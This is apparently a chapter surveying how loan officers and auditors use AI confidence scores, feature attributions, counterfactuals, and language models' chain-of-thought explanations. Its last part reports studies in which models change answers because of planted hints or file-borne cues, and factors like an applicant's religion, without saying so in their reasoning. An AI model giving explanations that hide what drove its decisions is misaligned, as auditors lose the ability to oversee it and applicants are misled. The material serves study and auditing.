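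Steyvers and colleagues then looked at the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to make use of the hedges. Across the multiple-choice experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. The loan officer can learn from a hedge that an answer is doubtful, but she still needs a document to check or someone to ask.

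Words for confidence are also vague. Fregosi and colleagues note that some researchers have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. If the officer sees "fairly confident", the log should record both the phrase and the number it was based on, so that the auditor can check whether the phrase was justified.

People's response to a confident answer may also depend on what the answer claims. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true, with help from a fictitious lie detector. Participants gave their verdicts on a 100-point scale. The more confident the detector was that an account was a lie, the further participants' verdicts were from the detector's. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because someone who ignored the detector and always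 chose the midpoint would differ from a hesitant verdict by less than 10 points and from a very confident one by at least 40.

Participants resisted the detector more when it called an account a lie, and the scale does not explain why. Their verdicts in those cases were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" than the detector's, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called an account truthful. Loconte and colleagues point to people's habit of assuming honesty and the negative social consequences of accusing someone. The resistance made the verdicts worse. Participants who used a detector with 89% accuracy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. A loan officer might similarly hesitate to accept a confident warning that an applicant's payslip is forged.

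The effect of a prediction set, such as one produced by conformal prediction, depends partly on whether people may choose an answer outside it. Suppose the document sorter's sets include the true type for 90 of 100 files. If the software allows only types in the set, the clerk might get 84 files right, and even a perfect clerk could get no more than 90. If she may choose any type, she might also get 4 of the 10 files whose sets omit the true type, but wrongly choose a type outside the set for 6 of the 84 she would have got right, leaving her with 82. Free choice helps only if she can tell when to distrust the set, and she would need the same skill to use a confidence score.

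### Accurate numbers or adjusted ones

If people misread accurate confidence scores, a supplier might adjust the scores until people respond to them well. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting income. They first recorded how people used advice with roughly calibrated confidence. People left their response unchanged about half the time. The researchers then trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find the distortion of the confidence scores that should make people's final answers most accurate.

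The distortion keeps the AI's choice but changes the confidence shown with it. If L is the log-odds of the AI's true confidence, log(c / (1 − c)), the display shows

1 / (1 + e^−(αL + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence is the same as the original. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and no answer appears with less than 73%. The fitted distortion also exaggerated confidence. In a test with British participants, showing the distorted confidence instead of the original raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

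This worked because the AI alone was more accurate (78% to 90%) than participants alone (64% to 73%) on all four tasks. Almost anything that made participants agree with it more often would have raised their scores. The gains were larger on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. But when an officer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, exaggerated confidence hides the cases she most needs to check.

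Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They did not study how people's behaviour changes over time, which is why Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two sets of results. An officer might follow an exaggerated score at first, then distrust every score after a few confident errors. Li and colleagues also warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could manipulate confidence. For example, a software company that charges for each automated decision would profit if officers overruled its model less often.

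Another kind of adjustment does not require a false number. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) starts from the problem that a calibrated score can still mislead someone who combines it sensibly with her own judgement. Suppose the model gives some applicants a 60% chance of repaying and others 70%, and both figures are accurate on average. In each group the officer feels doubtful about half of the applicants and confident about the rest:

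| Model's estimate | Share who repay when the officer is doubtful | Share who repay when she is confident | Share who repay overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

This could happen if a polished application impressed her and the polish was a bad sign. If the lender wants to approve only applicants with at least a 75% chance of repaying, she should approve the applicants she doubts and refuse the ones she likes, which nobody would do without being told. She cannot make the best decisions as long as she favors an applicant more when either her own confidence or the model's estimate is higher.

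The model's and the officer's confidence are aligned if an applicant who scores at least as high as another on both is never less likely to repay. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule. In the table it is 40 percentage points, the difference between 80% and 40% in the first row. To remove it, the lender can calibrate the model's estimate separately for each level of the officer's confidence, a method called multicalibration. The display would then show the actual repayment rate, 80% or 40%, instead of 60%, depending on the officer's confidence in the applicant.

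The practical benefit has been small so far. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card game with 703 people. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red, and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which 21 cards participants saw.

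Participants whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. That difference also reflects the different cards the groups saw. In a fairer test, another group saw the same kind of misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but with multicalibrated confidence. Multicalibration cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect larger gains from finer adjustments or more data.

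Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses this mathematically using regret, the total value a person loses while learning compared with someone who already knows the best policy. If the person has H levels of confidence, the AI has B levels and the person makes T decisions, in the worst case regret grows at least as fast as √(H · B · T). With perfect alignment, the person can keep regret to about √(H · T · log T), which does not depend on B.

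This is because the officer has less to learn under alignment. With four levels of her own confidence and ten of the model's, she would otherwise have to learn the right decision for 40 combinations. Under alignment she needs to learn only four cut-offs in the model's confidence, one for each level of her own, above which she should approve. But the proof assumes that she learns the true outcome whether she approves or refuses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of a doctor who starts antibiotics before a laboratory result arrives and then sees the result. A lender does not find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

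Multicalibration is therefore the better answer in principle, because it adapts the score to the officer without deceiving her. But she has to record her own confidence before she sees the model's, which takes time on every file, and the lender needs enough known outcomes for each combination of her confidence and the model's. Until it has them, it should show ordinary calibrated scores. If it adjusts the scores, the log should include the original score, the adjusted score and the officer's first judgement, so that the auditor can see what she knew and what the display added.

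## Feature attributions and counterfactuals: explaining a model from outside

Even a well-calibrated confidence score does not show the loan officer which facts about the applicant produced it. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Software can compute both by running the model on altered applications and comparing the results, so an auditor can explain a rented model's outputs this way by querying it, without seeing inside it.

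Suppose the lender's model takes two inputs, income and debt, and outputs the probability of approval. The average output over all applicants is 0.50, but this applicant gets 0.20. The output averages 0.40 when the software keeps this applicant's income and fills in other applicants' debts, and 0.35 when it keeps the debt and fills in other applicants' incomes. Together, the two inputs account for a drop of 0.30, which an attribution method has to divide between them.

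### LIME: fitting a simple model near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The software makes many altered copies of the input and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and counts copies close to the original more heavily. The simple model g is the one that minimises

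Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy of the original input x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. The weight π(z) is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Altered copies of a text leave out some words, and altered copies of a photograph have some patches greyed out.

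The loan model has two inputs, so there are only four cases for the sum to fit. If the applicant's real file has a weight of 1, each file with one input hidden has 0.5 and the file with both hidden has 0.25, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.522 and subtracts 0.133 for income and 0.183 for debt. It gives the applicant 0.206 instead of the model's 0.20. A plain sum cannot match all four cases, because low income and high debt together lower the output by 0.05 more than their separate effects added together.

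Other weights would give slightly different numbers, and users have to choose σ themselves. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on LIME, warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting the simple model. One source is that the altered copies are random, so a second run can produce different numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will fit a model that is strongly curved even close to the applicant. The features must also be able to express the model's reason. For example, greying out patches of a photograph cannot reveal that a model labels pictures "retro" because they are sepia.

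### SHAP: averaging over every order

Another approach is to reveal the inputs one at a time and record how the output changes. Each input's measured effect depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. The method comes from 1950s game theory, where it was used to divide a joint gain among players.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
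| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.125 | −0.175 |

The two values add up to −0.30, the whole difference between this applicant and the average. For M inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average output when the software has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

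Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called the resulting attributions SHAP values. They proved that among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the values add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values with a particular set of weights. In the loan case, those weights force the sum to be exact for the applicant and the average, and count the other two cases equally. The fit then gives −0.125 and −0.175.

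Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so most software estimates the values from a sample, and the estimates may be poor. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, cites experiments on classifiers with more features in which the importance scores from tools like SHAP had almost no correlation with the exact scores.

### Baselines and correlated inputs

The value of −0.125 for income is relative to the average applicant. The lender could instead compare this applicant with people it approved. Suppose the model's average output for those people is 0.80. Replacing their incomes with this applicant's lowers the average to 0.50, and replacing only their debts lowers it to 0.60.

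| Baseline | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.125 | −0.175 | −0.30 |
| Approved applicants | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.60 |

Debt is the main reason in the first row and income in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both rows are correct. An applicant who wants to know what separates her from successful applicants needs the second row, and any attribution should come with its baseline.

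When inputs are correlated, the result also depends on how the software fills in missing values. Suppose a different model ignores debt and gives 0.80 to people with high incomes and 0.20 to people with low incomes. Half of all applicants are in each group, but 90% of people with high debts have low incomes. This applicant has a low income and high debts. If the software fills in incomes from all applicants, knowing the debt changes nothing, and the average stays at 0.50. If it uses only the incomes of people with similar debts, the average drops to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26.

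| How the software fills in the missing income | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| From all applicants | −0.30 | 0 |
| From applicants with similar debts | −0.18 | −0.12 |

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the second method but often compute them by the first because it is easier. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites examples in which the second method gives large values to completely irrelevant features, as it does here. But the first method runs the model on unlikely combinations, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, where the model had little or no training data and its output may be meaningless. The first method is still better for an auditor who wants to know whether the model used debt.

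### Gradient methods

A model's gradient is the rate at which its output changes as each input changes slightly, written ∂f/∂xᵢ for input i. Developers with access to a neural network's internals can calculate it for every input with little computing. An outsider without that access has to estimate it by changing one input at a time.

A gradient can miss an input that matters. Suppose the probability of approval rises by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income up to $60,000 and then stays level. For someone who earns $80,000 the gradient is zero, even though a good income is the reason for approval. Integrated gradients, a method that deals with this problem, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input b to the real input x and multiplies it by the distance:

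IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of $40,000, the gradient is 0.01 per $1,000 for the first half of the line and zero for the second, so it averages 0.005. Multiplying by 40 gives income an attribution of 0.20, which equals the rise in the output. With a baseline of $60,000, income's attribution would be zero. A related method, SmoothGrad, averages the explanations for many noisy copies of the input to reduce random speckle in images.

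### When methods disagree

SHAP and integrated gradients can give different answers even with the same baseline. Suppose a model limits a customer's loan to the smaller of two amounts: the $100,000 her income would support and the $300,000 her collateral would support. With a baseline of zero for both, SHAP attributes $50,000 to each input, because neither raises the limit without the other. Integrated gradients attributes the full $100,000 to income, because income is the smaller amount at every point on the line from the baseline to her actual values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar conflict between the two methods and note that it was unclear which was correct. The answer from integrated gradients would be more useful to this customer, since more collateral would not get her a larger loan.

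*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a more troubling example, in which a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts seven for arts students from cities, four for arts students from elsewhere and none for everyone else. For an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status alone determines the prediction. Yet its exact Shapley value is 0, while being from a city gets 0.08 and studying science gets −0.50. If the model instead predicted three activities for the arts students from cities and two for those from elsewhere, honours status would get the largest value, even though the rule for honours students would be the same.

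Shapley values divide the difference between this student's prediction and the average of about 1.4 among the features. Honours status raises the prediction for science students but lowers it for arts students, so the effects cancel and it gets a score of zero. The arithmetic is sound. The article concludes that such scores mislead people, which is true of anyone who reads a zero as "this made no difference".

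### Counterfactuals: the nearest approved application

An applicant may care less about how to divide up 0.30 than about what would have led to a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people exactly that. In their example, the lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered a loan at £45,000. To find such a statement, software searches for the input x′ that

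minimises ‖x′ − x‖ while f(x′) reaches the required output

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance from the real application. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, describe how the search can also exclude changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger.

Wachter and colleagues say a counterfactual can help the applicant understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Suppose the lender's model approves people whose income exceeds their debts by at least $40,000. The refused applicant's file shows an income of $48,000 and debts of $20,000, which leaves her $12,000 short. If she learns that an income of $60,000 would have been enough, she can reply that her payslips imply $61,000 and that the lender used last year's tax return. An auditor can check that $60,000 would have been enough by querying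 the model once. Neither of them has to understand the model, and the software company can keep its trade secrets.

But $60,000 is only one of many answers. The applicant could also have repaid $12,000 of debt, or earned $6,000 more and repaid $6,000. The mixed option is nearest in a straight line, at about $8,500 instead of $12,000. If the software counts how many inputs change, either single change is nearer. If it treats a dollar of extra income as harder to obtain than a dollar of repayment, repaying the debt comes first. Wachter and colleagues do not settle on one measure of distance. They suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

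A counterfactual can be true of the model and still be bad advice. It assumes that every other input stays the same, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose years of job tenure, which another model might count against her. Fokkema and colleagues explain that some researchers therefore recommend actions instead of new input values, and use a causal model to work out what each action would change. This requires knowledge of cause and effect that a lender may not have. Fokkema and colleagues also cite evidence that counterfactuals are often far from any real case in the data, so hardly anybody may have the suggested combination of income, debt and age.

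The advice can also become outdated, since the applicant may take a year to repay her debt and the lender may retrain the model in that time. In the earlier example, the lender had just lowered its risk threshold from 15% to 12%, so it would have again refused anyone who had reduced their risk to 14%. Fokkema and colleagues cite several methods for finding counterfactuals that remain valid after such changes. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then bear the risk of a change in the market.

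### Why useful advice sometimes has to jump

Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for some models, useful advice must sometimes differ sharply between people with nearly identical applications. They call an attribution method robust if small changes in the input never change the explanation abruptly, and recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that would help whenever such a change is within the person's reach. For any way of measuring what helps, there is a model for which no attribution method has both properties. The proof covers counterfactuals too, because the difference between x′ and x, like an attribution, is a list of numbers, one per feature.

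Their example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person is sufficiently lighter or darker than the background. Suppose the difference must be at least 10 units, and the user can change it by up to 12. Someone who is 5 units lighter than the background has to become lighter still, because becoming dark enough would take a change of 15 units. For the same reason, someone who is 5 units darker has to become darker. If the advice changed smoothly between these two pictures, the user with some picture in between would be told to change nothing, even though they could change it enough to be accepted.

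The conflict arises even in a model as simple as this squared difference, though linear models avoid it. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that methods could return a set of explanations instead of one. Lenders should list the options and accept that similar applicants may get very different advice, since an applicant gains little from advice that resembles her neighbour's if it does not get her a loan.

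### What an attribution reveals about the model

People often use an attribution to predict what the model would do with a different input. An officer who sees −0.125 for income may assume that more income would raise the probability of approval. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, these predictions can be no better than guessing.

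The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a plain sum of separate effects, each input gets the value it would get alone. The theorem also requires that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Finally, the possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a variety of simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

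A model with income as its only input shows why the theorem holds. If its output is 0.20 for an applicant with $48,000 and 0.50 on average, a complete method must give income −0.30. In one such model the output rises just above $48,000, and in another it falls, but the attribution is the same because the average depends mostly on incomes far from this one. Formally, let sensitivity be the chance of recognising one kind of model and specificity the chance of recognising the other, each in the worst case. Any rule that relies only on the attribution has

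specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and no rule can beat that trade-off.

This result describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on the models that lenders actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions showed which direction to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they focus on the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method performed close to chance.

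SHAP was never meant to answer these questions, since the value −0.125 compares this applicant with an average and does not predict the effect of a raise. This limitation rules out much of what people use SHAP for. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials whose researchers took SHAP values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on survival.

Their alternative is to query the model directly, many times. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random queries within a distance δ of the applicant detect a change of at least ε with probability

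1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5% change in one input and a 1% change in the output, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries give 92%. The cost grows quickly when several inputs change together. For ten inputs, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

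An auditor with one question about one applicant needs far fewer queries. She can rerun the file with incomes from $48,000 to $70,000 in steps of $1,000, which takes 23 queries, and see where the decision changes. If the model's outputs vary between identical runs, she has to repeat each step. She also needs the right to query the model that made the decision, and the lender should secure that right in its contract with the software company.

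### Rankings that change with retraining

Refusal letters often list reasons in order of importance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the model's own attributions, a stable one stays the same when the lender retrains the model, and a complete one orders every pair of inputs without ties. (This sense of "complete" differs from the one about adding up.) They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

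Income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies more on income and the next a model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must rank one above the other. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The theorem assumes only that retraining can produce both orders.

Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models in a simulation with several correlated kinds of income and compared the main reasons for refusing each applicant. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason differed between models. Correlation alone does not cause this instability. In real data from the lending platform Lending Club, three groups of inputs were correlated but no ranking was unstable, because one input in each pair was clearly more important. Across 77 public datasets, 68% had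 at least one correlated pair whose order of importance changed in more than a tenth of the retrained models.

DASH, the paper's remedy, trains at least 25 models, averages their SHAP values and reports a tie when two inputs are too close to separate. In the simulation, this made every applicant's main reason stable. But 25 models may not be enough. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei still swapped places in the ranking about 30% of the time after averaging over 25 models. According to the paper's formula, that pair would need about 120.

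A more basic limitation for the loan applicant is that DASH averages over 25 models other than the one that refused her, so it describes what models of that type tend to rely on. If the lender's model relied on the debt ratio, a faithful account of her refusal should mention it, even if next year's model would rely on income. DASH suits claims about which factors generally predict default. To explain a single refusal, the lender should report the attributions of the model it used and note which of the top reasons are nearly interchangeable.

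### Saliency maps that ignore the model

For images, attributions usually appear as saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until none of the learned weights remained. A map that explains the network should change completely as a result.

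Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, a method that uses the gradients at a late layer of the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible through several more rounds because the method multiplies gradients by the input image. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and concluded that an analyst could mistake the resulting integrated-gradients maps for genuine ones.

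Later work has qualified the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it examined that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the result depends on the task and the data, and guided backpropagation passes a modified version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original test to check the maps of a new image classifier. Passing the test shows little, since a map of pure noise computed from the weights would also change when the weights do. A clear failure is more informative, because a map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained one.

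### Finding a model that relies on an artefact

Attributions have been most useful for discovering that a model works for the wrong reason. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%. A version without many of these words scored lower on the original test (89%) but higher on the websites (69%), so comparing only test scores would have favored the worse model.

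They also trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned it.

These results are compatible with the theorem about guessing. The classifiers depended on one conspicuous clue in case after case, and a person who keeps seeing "Posting" or a patch of snow highlighted does not need precise numbers to become suspicious. An auditor can then confirm the suspicion by querying the model directly, with the word deleted or the snow replaced with grass, to see whether the answer changes. For the lender, a suspicious input might be the format of the uploaded file, if applicants from one branch all send scans and that branch has had many defaults.

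Attributions that reveal no problem are much weaker evidence than those that do. The method may have missed a factor that matters for only a few applicants, or split a factor's influence among correlated inputs so that none stands out. Research cited by Fokkema and colleagues has also shown that a model's owner can make post-hoc explanations look innocent while the model remains biased. An auditor who suspects that the model penalises applicants from a particular district should therefore change only the address on a sample of real files and count how many decisions change.

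## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

If the lender's model is a language model, the loan officer can ask it why it recommended a refusal and get a fluent reply within seconds. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Both kinds of text can express reasons that a list of input scores cannot, such as a doubt about an employer's letter. But a model generates them in the same way as any other text, so they may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

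### Reasoning, justifications and summaries

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the chain can affect the answer. A requested justification is one the model writes when a user asks for reasons after the answer, so it cannot have affected that answer. If the software does not pass the earlier reasoning back to the model, the model writes the justification without access to that reasoning. Many products show a shortened version of the chain of thought, called a reasoning summary, instead of the original.

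Suppose the chain of thought for the refused applicant is three pages long and includes a remark that her employer's letter looks unprofessional. The summary might mention only that the model reviewed her income, debts and credit history. The justification might be that her debts are high for her income. Someone who read only the summary or the justification would not learn about the remark.

The officer normally sees an answer with a summary or a justification, and the auditor often sees no more. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), developers who connect their software to Claude or to OpenAI's models receive only a summary of the reasoning, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model. The full reasoning of the Claude models it examined was about five times as long as the summaries. The summary for one mathematics problem covered only the formatting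 of the answer. An auditor would also want to know that, in 9 of 18 cases, the answer appeared in Claude Opus's hidden reasoning before it was derived.

The lender can get the full text if it uses an open-weight model, whose trained values anyone can download. Most recent tests of faithfulness use such models for the same reason, and their results may not hold for the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep private.

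### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Researchers often accept a model's stated reasoning as a true account of how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among medical papers, 16 out of 42 did so.

The main way to test that assumption is to add a hint to a question. For example, a tester at the lender could run old applications through the model twice, once unchanged and once with a note saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. Suppose the note turns 40 approvals into refusals, and the reasoning mentions the note in 10 of them. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint, which is 25% in this example.

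Turpin and colleagues popularised this approach in 2023. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how they built sets of similar questions that differed in a feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, that changed the model's answer but never appeared in its reasoning. In 2025 an Anthropic study tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so an auditor should not take length as a sign of completeness.

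Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The five kinds that consisted of added text led models to switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what it was in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

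Some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint, because Young ran each version of a question once and a model's answers can vary between identical runs. Where an answer changed by chance, reasoning that left out the hint was accurate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary between identical runs too, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. The lender's tester could reduce this problem by running each application several times with and without the note.

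The test also ignores most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) object that it looks only at cases in which the answer changes. If a note from the branch manager made the model more confident in a refusal it would have recommended anyway, the test would not detect that effect.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

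Suppose the reasoning says that a professor favours answer C, then argues for C entirely from chemistry. It mentions the hint but does not present it as a reason. Whether this counts as faithful strongly affects the results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases without such phrases. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave a rate of 69.7%.

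| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

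The scoring method also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first when scored by the phrase search and panel but seventh when scored by Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A lender therefore cannot compare two suppliers' faithfulness rates unless both used the same scoring method.

The better method depends on what the reader needs. An auditor looking for leads can use an explanation that only mentions the professor's or the branch manager's view, because she can then investigate whether that view affected the decision. An applicant who asks for the reason needs the stricter standard.

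### What the final answer leaves out

The final answer usually contains less about the hint than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases in which models had chosen the hinted wrong answer. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55.4% of cases. They appeared in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8% and only in the answer in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used such words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

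Young suggests that this is a by-product of training that rewards only correct answers. The set-up may also explain part of it, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons. A reply that gave little more than a letter had no room to mention the hint. The chains of thought were also much longer than the answers, so they were more likely to contain a keyword by chance, particularly a common one like "source" or "pattern". Even so, an officer who reads only the final answers will miss most of the influences that the reasoning would have revealed.

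### Influences that arrive in files

In these tests, the hint was part of the question, but the lender's model gets most of its information from uploaded documents and other programs. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested how much the location of a hint matters. They asked 15 open-weight models about contested subjects, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied a hint about the user's views. The hint was either in the user's message or in the reply to a tool call, and it either stated the user's preference outright or left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

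For answers that matched the user's preference, Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the cue came from a tool, and all recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Some answers may have matched the preference for other reasons, although the researchers excluded cases in which the model had committed to a position without any cue.

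Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed at least partly because the models left out more of the influence of cues in messages. A lender that tells a model to "explain which documents affected your decision" may therefore not get a complete list. For example, if the model followed an email in the applicant's file suggesting that the branch wants fewer approvals, it would be following an implied cue from a file, the combination that models recorded least.

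### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that influence language models' decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions but go unmentioned in their reasoning. Their software had a language model suggest possible factors, then wrote two versions of each application that differed only in the factor being tested. It flagged a factor if changing it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

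On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. In one pair, the model refused the version without that sentence, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the version with the sentence, with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Each looks reasonable alone, so an auditor who saw only one of the two files would have had no reason to be suspicious.

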